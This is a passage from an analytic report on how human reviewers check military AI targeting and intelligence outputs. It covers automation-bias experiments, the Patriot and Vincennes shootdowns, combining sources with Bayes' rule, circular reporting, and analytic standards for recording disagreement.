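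Those figures still include people whose first answer was already wrong, so wrong advice could not mislead them. The bottom row removes them by assuming that first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, which was 77 percent of the time for cadets and 52 percent for civilians. The cadets would then have started with the right answer in about 199 of roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, and they abandoned it 20 times after the AI's advice. This rate matters most to a commander who relies on a competent reviewer to stop a bad recommendation. It is only an estimate, because the test rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not.

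Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. The trial counts make this conclusion doubtful, because the researchers counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it, even when their first answer was already right.

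The paper describes keeping only the trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which should have excluded people who already agreed with the AI. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, leaving roughly 260 trials for the cadets and 780 for the civilians. The reported totals of 516 and 1,592 are about twice as high and close to the expected number of easier trials with any AI advice. The 44 to 45 percent therefore probably includes many people who agreed with the AI from the start.

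The practice scores give a rough estimate of the true rate. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials and kept their first answer in 229. If they were already right in 199 trials, as their practice scores suggest, they rejected a useful correction in about 30 of the other 59, or half. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 304 of 382, or 80 percent. On these estimates, aversion is still common, but the cadets were better than the civilians at both accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice. Checking this would require each person's first answer in every trial. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

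It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI chatbots came into everyday use in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap does not matter much because recognising an aircraft from its wings and tail requires no knowledge of technology. But the experiment measures how people respond to AI advice, and seeing chatbots make mistakes during those years could have changed that. The researchers acknowledge that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from the later date.

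The groups differed in other ways too. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also scored much higher in practice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the result. In their model, however, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Some difference between the groups affected the result, but the comparison cannot show that it was the cadets' AI training.

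The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians. In real use, the cadets' response would be sensible if the test record was sound. In the experiment it gave them no advantage, because the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. A misleading claim about testing could therefore do particular harm among people who have learned to ask whether a system has been tested.

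### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested Israeli military personnel on a task closer to targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 people and a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

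*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

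The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But approval rates don't measure how often reviewers are right. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed strikes are justified and 20 are not. With little information, reviewers approve 60 of the justified strikes and 5 of the unjustified ones. With a detailed explanation, they approve 70 and 15. Approvals rise from 65 to 85, but the number of correct decisions, counting both approvals and rejections, is still 75, and three times as many unjustified strikes go ahead.

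A preference for human intelligence is a bias, known as algorithm aversion, only if the AI's information deserved as much trust as the officers'. An Israeli officer who knows that a phone-tracking system often follows the wrong person has good reason to ask for a human source, particularly if many civilians could die. To show that the extra detail improved judgement, the researchers would need to test it on cases with known answers, including some in which the AI was wrong. The detail would have to lead reviewers to approve more of the good strikes without approving more of the bad ones.

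Approval can also depend on things unrelated to the evidence. According to a reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post, the study linked higher approval to vengefulness towards the adversary. If that is right, an interface that raises approval among vengeful reviewers could make their decisions worse.

### Shoot or hold fire in Australia

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 Australian experiment that did compare decisions with a right answer. In it, 81 trainee officers operated a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near friendly troops, and either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run. Some strangers carried a weapon and others a phone or camera. The clips had correct AI-style labels, incorrect labels or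 none. The researchers defined the right decision by the law of war and the rules of engagement, which required positive identification of hostile intent.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong, even though the task was hard enough for accurate labels to help. In one set of clips, the trainees made far more mistakes when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, but an accurate "camera" label did not measurably reduce those mistakes.

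One possible reason is that the researchers had told participants that the labels could be wrong, so some trainees may have ignored them and relied on their own judgement. With 81 people and 972 decisions, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. Still, the result shows a risk in simply warning reviewers about AI errors, because a general warning gives them a reason to doubt every label but no way to recognise the wrong ones.

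### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Discussions of automation bias often cite the Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In the first, on 22 March, a US battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from Iraq, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot had displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The system's criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them.

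The Patriot crew made another check by sending the aircraft a coded identification signal. The aircraft did not reply, almost certainly because of a fault that its own crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had not received one set of codes used by coalition aircraft. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

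The crew accepted a wrong output, but they had not ignored contrary evidence on their screens. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that they had followed existing procedures. The case fits Kahn and colleagues' argument that when procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior officers, not an individual operator's bias.

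The usual counterexample is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output, but the official inquiry does not support that account. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff points out that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and left that decision to people.

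A crew member wrongly announced that the airliner was an F-14 after picking up a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had to move the search area by hand to keep it on the airliner, so the code may have come from a military aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. Nobody in the ship's combat centre disputed the label, although one officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial.

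The system had correct altitude data for the airliner, which was climbing steadily, and the read-outs on individual consoles would have shown this. One operator nevertheless reported several times that it was descending towards the ship. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. He later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time.

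Accounts differ on why the crew believed that the airliner was descending. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, favoured the medical experts' explanation that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the operator's perception. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about the airliner by its original tracking number, but the computer had since given the airliner a new number and assigned the old one to a US Navy jet. The reply that the aircraft was descending was true of the jet. Both problems may have contributed, but they call for different solutions. Training might help an operator under stress, while software designers could stop the system from reusing numbers during an engagement.

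The effect of the altitude error is also uncertain. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching and had not answered warnings. He still recommended that the large screens show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because nobody saw a correct machine identification and disbelieved it. The crew trusted one another's reports and did not check them against the instruments. The captain of the nearby USS Sides even put somewhat too much faith in the technology. He judged that the aircraft was an airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes's radar gave it a better picture.

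Telling both crews to "question the machine" would not have been enough. The Patriot crew needed another source of information or permission to wait. The Vincennes crew needed to look at the machine more often and to have its most important readings on a screen the captain could see.

### From experiments to real operations

The experiments did not reproduce the conditions of either shootdown. West Point cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the entire survey and earned a small amount of course credit. No participant had been on shift all night, and no lives depended on their answers. People who know they are being studied may also take more care than they would during a night shift.

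The largest gap between the aircraft experiments and operational use is repetition. The experiments had ten test rounds, and about half of the advice was wrong. An analyst might see several hundred outputs in a shift, nearly all of them correct. The loss of vigilance described in the 2016 review could hardly develop in ten rounds with such poor advice. Participants also received no feedback after practice, so they could not learn from experience how far to trust the adviser. The rates of 8 and 18 percent may therefore be too low for a tired reviewer of a reliable system, though they could be too high for an experienced reviewer who knows the system's usual mistakes.

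The aircraft experiments did not test errors of omission. Participants always had an aircraft to identify, and those who received no advice could not change their answer. The results therefore do not show how often a reviewer would overlook a launcher that the software had failed to mark.

Command pressure could matter more than any individual tendency. Participants in the Israeli experiment were wary of AI recommendations, yet reviewers of Lavender's targets in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each. Both can be true if the pressure and rules in Gaza discouraged checks that the same people would have wanted to make in an experiment. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions taken in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. On their account, too, an experiment on individual soldiers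 would miss the most important decision, which commanders made.

Real stakes could also make people more cautious. The Israeli participants' preference for human intelligence was strongest when a strike threatened many civilians, and might be stronger still in a real one. It is therefore hard to predict from a survey whether a particular unit will trust its software too much or too little.

Attitude surveys are even further removed from the work reviewers do. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that US troops' willingness to work with AI depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. But stated trust may not predict behaviour. In the West Point study, people's general attitudes to AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

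The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting error rates. If researchers randomly assign people to see more or less information and the groups decide differently, the amount of information probably caused the difference. A unit has to measure for itself whether the effect lasts through a month of night shifts.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence on explanations is the most direct, but it is mixed. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the preference for human intelligence, though higher approval does not prove better judgement. Outside the military, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations can also reduce excessive trust. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias research and warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations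 can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

A good explanation gives the reviewer something to check. "Launcher: long vehicle with a military appearance" mostly makes the label sound more convincing. "Launcher: vehicle 13 metres long, measured in the 09:40 image" lets the reviewer open the image and measure the vehicle. If the explanation comes from a language model, the reviewer also has to confirm that the image exists.

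The same 2025 review lends support to prompts that make people look for contrary evidence. According to Kahn and colleagues, it concluded that the most effective designs encourage users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. For example, before approving a launcher, the reviewer might have to name the most likely alternative and open one source that could confirm it. None of the military experiments described here tested such a prompt. The prompt could easily become a formality if reviewers can type "none found" without looking, so the software should record whether they opened a source.

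There are strong reasons to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the software's answer, but less evidence that this helps. A person who has not seen the answer cannot be influenced by it, and searching an image before the software's boxes appear could reveal objects that the software missed. In the two aircraft experiments, all participants answered before receiving advice, so there was no comparison group to show whether this order helped. Some participants still abandoned correct answers after receiving the advice.

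Judging first also leaves a record. If a unit stores the reviewer's first answer, the software's answer and the final decision, it can count how often reviewers changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the software's, and how often they did the reverse. These counts are hard to reconstruct from final decisions alone, as the uncertainty over algorithm aversion at West Point shows. Doing the work twice takes time, so a busy unit could require a first answer for a random tenth of the outputs and for all the most dangerous ones.

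The evidence that training helps reviewers is indirect. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians, but the two groups differed in too many ways to attribute this to the cadets' education. The nine-country survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it. A one-hour introduction that mainly demonstrates what a system can do might therefore lead reviewers to rely on it too much. The survey did not test this, however, because nobody in it received a course.

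The content of training probably matters more than its length. The Patriot crew were fully trained, but their training taught them to trust the system and gave them little practice with false alarms. Australian trainees who were told only that labels could be wrong apparently gained nothing from the correct ones. Practice would be more useful if reviewers saw both correct and incorrect outputs from the system they will use, and learned the right answer after each decision. They could then learn, for example, that the system often confuses fuel tankers with launchers but rarely makes mistakes with ships.

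Units could test these remedies by randomly assigning reviewers to see the software's answer either immediately or only after giving their own, then comparing the share of planted errors each group catches. If one group catches 70 percent and the other 80 percent, a unit would need about 290 planted errors per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if a few reviewers made most of the decisions. A single unit planting 40 errors a month would take more than a year, but ten such units working together could finish in six or seven weeks.

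## Combining machine outputs with human intelligence

Even a reviewer who trusts the software the right amount still has to combine its output with an analyst's opinion, an informant's report and data from other sensors. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. To use it, the reviewer needs a starting probability and, for each piece of evidence, an estimate of how much more likely that evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

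Suppose a command is examining 1,000 buildings, of which about 100 (10 percent) are military. A model marks 90 of the 100 military buildings as military, but also 90 of the 900 civilian ones. The model is therefore nine times as likely to mark a military building as a civilian one (90 percent against 10 percent). Half of the 180 marked buildings are military, so a mark raises a building's chance of being military from 10 to 50 percent.

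An equally accurate analyst then studies new radar images of the 180 buildings that the model labeled military. If the analyst's errors are independent of the model's, the analyst agrees with the model on 81 of the 90 military buildings and 9 of the 90 civilian ones. A building that both label military then has a 90 percent chance of being military (81 out of 90). But if the analyst only rereads the database entry that the model used, the analyst will agree on all 180 buildings and the chance stays at 50 percent, although the commander sees the same agreement in both cases.

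The same calculation is shorter in odds:

final odds = starting odds × ratio for the model × ratio for the analyst

A 10 percent chance that a building is military is odds of 1 to 9. If the model's output and an analyst's independent agreement each have a likelihood ratio of 9, together they raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. An analyst who rereads the model's source would have agreed whether the building was military or not, so that agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at the 1 to 1, or 50 percent, that the model's output gives by itself.

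Agreement therefore adds confidence only to the extent that the two judgments rest on separate evidence. Most real cases fall between fully separate and fully shared evidence. If the analyst uses a new image but the same outdated map, and so repeats 45 of the model's 90 false alarms, the chance that a detection they agree on is correct is 64 percent (81 out of 126). The reviewer needs to estimate how often the second source would have agreed if the first had been wrong.

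The same formula can incorporate an informant's report. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a building holds missiles, and a delivery driver reports that it does. If informants with a similar record give such reports three times as often when missiles are present as when they are not, the odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, or 96 percent. Evidence can also lower the odds. If 30 percent of missile stores have no visible guards, compared with 90 percent of ordinary warehouses, an image without guards divides the odds by three and brings the chance back to 90 percent. A radar return from a lorry in the yard might not change the odds, since ordinary warehouses have lorries too.

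Evidence can be counted twice if it has already influenced the starting probability. If planners began at 10 percent instead of 2 percent because the driver had given them a tip, multiplying by three would count the tip again. A low starting probability also limits how far agreement can raise the estimate. At 1 percent, two independent yeses with ratios of 9 raise the chance only to 45 percent.

Staff can estimate the model's ratio from its measured error rates, but they will rarely have good figures for an informant, so they can try a range of ratios instead. If the analyst's ratio might be anywhere from 3 to 9, the building has a 75 to 90 percent chance of being military, and the commander should see both figures.

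People do not combine machine outputs with their own judgment well unaided. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes research by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own.

### One detection, many reports

*Circular reporting* occurs when a single piece of information comes back through several channels and looks like confirmation. On Monday, for example, a model marks a missile transporter at a warehouse. On Tuesday, a language model includes the detection in a daily summary. On Wednesday, an allied headquarters repeats the summary in its own report. On Thursday, an analyst asks a chatbot what is known about the warehouse, and its answer cites the detection, the summary and the allied report.

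Someone who treated these four items as independent, each with a ratio of 9, would put the chance that the warehouse is military at 99.9 percent. The right figure is still 50 percent, because all four come from one detection. An analyst can receive such repeated items without anyone lying or making a mistake. Detections from Maven's image models go to several other platforms, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. That makes the detections more useful, but it also means that the same one can reach an analyst through more than one platform.

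In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) used more than 20,000 calls to a language model to extract information from invented documents. When all the reports came from one document, a method that treated them as independent became more overconfident as the number of reports grew. The range it gave for the answer included the true value 94 percent of the time with one report, but only 26 percent of the time with 32. Bara then kept the number of reports fixed and increased the number of separate documents behind them. With 16 documents, the method that assumed independence did about as well as one that allowed for shared origins.

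Wording does not reliably show whether reports share a source. Two observers can describe a convoy in the same words, and a language model can retell one observation in ten different styles. Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can reliably distinguish copies from independent confirmation. In a test of software that groups similar reports, changing how the reports presented their information altered the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of true sources altered it by only 0.04.

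A second reading of the same document is not always worthless, because it may catch something that the first one missed. But repeated readings by the same model tend to repeat its mistakes. Bara found a correlation of about 0.72 between the errors, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A common formula for the number of independent readings that *m* related ones are worth is:

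m ÷ (1 + r × (m − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation. When *r* is 0.72, 32 readings reduce the reading errors about as much as 1.4 independent readings would, and adding more makes almost no difference. None of the readings can correct a mistake in the document itself. A unit that asks five copies of a model to vote on a summary therefore gains much less than it would from five independent opinions.

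The remedy is to track where information comes from. Each image, intercept or informant's report gets an identifier when it enters the system, and everything that people or software derive from it carries that identifier. The analyst's screen on Thursday could then show "4 reports, 1 original item: satellite image, Monday 09:40". If an analyst finds on Friday that the transporter was actually a crane, the software can use the same identifier to find and flag the summary, the allied report and the chatbot's answer.

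US intelligence rules partly address how to trace data to its source. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, requires agencies to keep data traceable from AI inputs to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". A separate standard from December 2024 covers public and commercial data. According to an unofficial guide by Pangea Research, a citation to a data reseller should identify who created the original data, where it is kept and any changes made to it. Without these details, two commercial databases containing the same purchased list of buildings could look like independent sources.

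A shared identifier shows a common origin, but staff still have to judge how much a second reading adds. Different identifiers do not guarantee independence, since two satellites can photograph the same decoy and two informants can repeat the same rumour. Tracking also fails whenever somebody passes on information by telephone or types it into a new document without the identifier.

### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

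The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) puts a standard border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" around intelligence products made by AI. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that commanders, the defense secretary and the president need to know when no person has touched a product, so that they can ask further questions.

The label also includes a grid that shows what the machine did, separating exploiting the image, which means working out what is in it, from disseminating the product. If a machine interpreted the image, the reviewer needs to know how often that model is wrong, but if it only distributed the product, the interpretation may still be an analyst's. Software fills in the label from information about the product, so busy staff cannot forget to add it.

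NGA has not published the label's full text. From what officials have described, it shows how a product was made but not how good it is. Their description does not include the model's error rate, the conditions in which it was tested, or whether another report uses the same image. A more useful label for a reviewer might read, "Image taken Monday 09:40. Model version 7. In desert tests, 31 percent of its launcher detections were correct. No analyst has examined this one."

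The label also does not mean that the product is worse than an analyst's. A reader who discounts everything inside the border will reject many correct detections. If the border appears on every product, readers may stop noticing it. Whitworth treated the label as a prompt for questions and said that a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and safe navigation.

A label on the original product is also of little use if it disappears when somebody copies the content. ODNI's directive is broader than NGA's label in this respect, because it requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. An analyst's report that relies heavily on an AI summary would presumably require this notice, but somebody has to decide how much influence is substantial.

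Such decisions will become more common. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. If these systems draft the main judgments and analysts edit the drafts, very little of what commanders read will be entirely human or entirely machine work.

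### When a pair beats its better member

A person and a machine working together may make a worse decision than the better of the two would make alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (−0.23).

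The result depended strongly on which of them was better. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
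| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the errors were independent, at least one of the person and the AI would have been right on 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews, and a pair that always knew which to believe could have matched those figures. The bird pairs came close, but the review pairs did worse than if they had accepted every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

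Maven's published figures from 2024 resemble those from the bird task, with analysts at 84 percent and the software at 60 percent. A better model could outperform the analysts, and a review that once improved accuracy might then reduce it. A unit can find out only by measuring the accuracy of the software alone, the reviewers alone and the two together.

The newest follow-up suggests that better AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human–AI pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. It is lower than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so this does not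 show that teamwork has got worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 in the earlier analysis showed no overall effect.

The 2024 analysis is more relevant to tools such as vehicle detectors because it covered mostly older, non-generative AI. The 2026 analysis excluded simple classifiers and is a better guide to summaries and plans. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger improvements over people alone in the 2026 one. The automated method may have introduced errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent agreed with 83 percent of the decisions on which papers to include after a full reading.

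Neither analysis is a good reason to remove reviewers from targeting. An average score can give the same weight to a mislabelled lorry and a bombed school, so a reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth keeping if they stop the worst mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways human oversight can reduce harm: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and outperforming both the person and the AI working alone. A command may need only error detection for a particular output, but it should then measure how many serious errors its reviewers catch.

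Direct evidence from intelligence work is scarce. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed research on these uses and found no paper that tested whether AI support made the resulting decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

### Four ways to divide the work

In one arrangement, the analyst records an answer before seeing the model's and a final answer afterwards. The first answer can count as separate evidence if the analyst did not use the same source as the model, but the final answer cannot, because the model has influenced it. The commander should therefore receive both. The 2024 meta-analysis does not help to judge this arrangement, because it did not list the order of judgments among the factors it tested.

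Work usually goes faster when a machine does it first and a person edits the result. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible computer intrusions. The researchers built an AI assistant that collected the evidence and drafted a report. During a four-month trial, analysts reused its output in more than 90 percent of the cases in which they consulted it, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time.

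The study measured reuse, not accuracy, and a 90 percent reuse rate could reflect good drafts or careless editing. The time saved is also uncertain because it relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. The assistant presented its evidence in the form that analysts already used and later added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which made checking easier. Banstola and colleagues concluded that this had the biggest effect on whether analysts used the assistant. A targeting draft could similarly include the original image beside each claim.

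An edited draft still gives the commander only one opinion, even if several people have put their names to it. Editors also tend to focus on what is in the draft, so they may miss a report that it leaves out. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 50 real security incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or added inaccuracies.

In a third arrangement, the analyst and the model work separately, and another person settles their disagreements. Suppose each is right about 900 of 1,000 images and their errors are independent. Both will be right about 810 images and both wrong about 10, and they will disagree on 180. If the third person decides 90 percent of those 180 correctly, 972 final answers will be right.

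The benefit shrinks if the errors overlap. If the analyst and the model each make 100 errors and share 50 of them, they disagree on only 100 images, and the final number of correct answers is 940. Of the 60 remaining errors, 50 never reached the third person because the analyst and the model had given the same wrong answer. The unit therefore also has to check a random sample of the images on which they agree. The third person should have access to new evidence and, where possible, should not know which answer came from the machine.

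The last arrangement sends easy cases to the machine and hard ones to people. It needs the fewest people, but somebody has to define "easy". If the software keeps every case with a confidence score above 95 percent, a combine harvester that it confidently labels as a launcher will never reach an analyst. Suppose the software keeps 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 of them wrong. A random check of 100 of those 800 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one error. The definition should also account for the consequences of an error, so that any building near a school goes to a person however confident the software is.

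Some evidence supports dividing the work, though mostly for a different kind of division. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to count as evidence. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different parts of a task. This held relative to both people alone and the better member of the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison does not prove cause and effect. With the work divided this way, software might measure every vehicle in a month of warehouse images while an analyst works out what the deliveries mean.

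A unit can use different arrangements for different tasks. Editing a machine's draft may be good enough for a fuel report that somebody can correct the next day. When a building might be a school, the extra work of making two separate judgments is small compared with the harm a mistake could do.

### Applying analytic standards to AI outputs

Intelligence agencies already have rules for handling evidence that varies in quality. The main American ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). According to Belfer Center (2024), they come from a law that drew on the findings of the 9/11 and weapons of mass destruction commissions. Under the directive, analysts are to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations. ODNI's 2025 directive on AI requires agencies to design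 their systems, where relevant, so that staff can follow these standards.

The quality of a human source includes its access, motives and possible bias. The closest equivalents for a model are the material it searched, its measured error rate in similar conditions and its known mistakes. The age of the evidence matters for both. Pangea Research describes the 2024 standard on public and commercial data, under which analysts cite AI tools in enough detail for readers to judge the result. The citation can include the model version and prompt for a language model, or the accuracy rate and score threshold for an image model.

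If a report cites both an informant and an AI summary of what the informant said, a hurried reader may count two sources. The citation for the summary should make clear that the AI processed the informant's report and did not observe anything itself.

Directive 203 also fixes the meaning of probability words:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
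| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the opening example, the building is "very likely" to be military if the analyst and the model are independent, but there is only a "roughly even chance" of it being military if they used the same source. A model's confidence score of 94 percent does not by itself justify "very likely", because it may not be a true probability.

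The UK's probability yardstick works similarly but uses different terms and leaves gaps between its ranges. For example, "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 percent, but an American reader might take it to mean much less. A language model that merges British and American reports could easily swap one term for another, so staff should keep the original percentage range beside each term.

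Probability is separate from confidence in the evidence. The directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers might confuse them. An analyst could write, "The warehouse very likely holds missiles. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on images from a single morning." A screen showing only "90 percent" would omit the low confidence, and a commander who knew about it might wait for another image.

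An analyst might consider three explanations for the warehouse: a missile store, a farm depot and a decoy. The analyst would then work out what each would look like. Heavy lorries fit all three, so they do little to distinguish between them. Deliveries that follow the harvest point to a depot, and a transporter that never leaves tracks suggests a decoy. As in the odds formula, evidence matters only if it is more likely under one explanation than another.

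AI can suggest alternative hypotheses quickly, but *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that generative models produce many that are convincing but wrong, and that analysts may give too much weight to their authoritative tone. Each suggestion should therefore come with an observation that could rule it out.

The CIA's planned assistants would also compare drafts with the standards, according to Defense One. Software could find a missing probability term or a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence. But whether "very likely" is the right term depends on the evidence, and a draft can meet every formal requirement while counting the same detection four times.

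### Getting disagreement to the commander

Directive 203 requires analysts to consider significant differences in judgment and bring them to their customers' attention. Its example is a difference between two intelligence agencies, but the principle also makes sense when an analyst disagrees with a model. In practice, such differences are often lost before the analysis reaches decision-makers. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the alternatives analysts considered and the source biases they weighed usually do not accompany the finished document. The analyst's note about the school in Minab never reached commanders.

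Averaging a model's estimate with an analyst's can hide a disagreement between them. If the model puts the chance that a building is military at 90 percent and the analyst puts it at 10 percent, the average is 50 percent. A commander who sees only "roughly even chance" will think both estimates were close to even. The two estimates were probably based on different evidence, and finding out what it was might settle the question within an hour.

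A useful record fits in a few lines: "Model: military, from Monday's satellite image. Analyst: probably a clinic, from a business listing and a separate street entrance. Unresolved. A drone image of the entrance would help." It gives both answers, the original evidence for each, and what could resolve the disagreement. The analyst should write it before any discussion, because people tend to soften their first view once they know what others think.

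The record has to be part of the target's entry in the system, not a comment in a separate file, so that it appears in every list that includes the target and on the screen where the commander approves the strike. If the commander goes ahead, the software should require a reason and store it with the two original answers. Assessors can later compare all three with what was in the building, and the unit will learn whose objections tend to be right.

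Staff should filter disagreements between analysts and models before they reach the commander. If an analyst and a model disagree on 180 of 1,000 images, reporting all 180 would bury the few that matter. Staff can settle most of them with another image and send up only those that remain open and could change the decision, along with a count of the rest. A brief might read: "40 targets proposed, 6 disputed, 4 resolved with new imagery, 2 unresolved." The commander should also hear about cases where an analyst overruled the machine's warning of civilians, since a record of only human objections to the machine's output would miss them.

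Analysts can take persistent concerns to ODNI's ombuds, an independent official who handles complaints about analytic standards. They normally have to use their own agency's procedures first, so this route is better suited to recurring faults, such as a model that keeps omitting caveats, than to concerns about a strike planned for the same night.

Even a well-designed record depends on people being willing to fill it in. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching US intelligence staff to stay silent. If that is right, an empty dissent field may mean everyone agreed or nobody dared to object. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. If reviewers reject wrong outputs in anonymous tests but almost never record an objection to a real target, the commander should not take their silence as agreement.

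## How much checking fits into a fast operation

Every check takes reviewers' time, which is limited by how many reviewers a command has and how many hours they work. If the software proposes more targets and the command adds no reviewers, each target gets less attention.

### What 20 reviewers can do in a day

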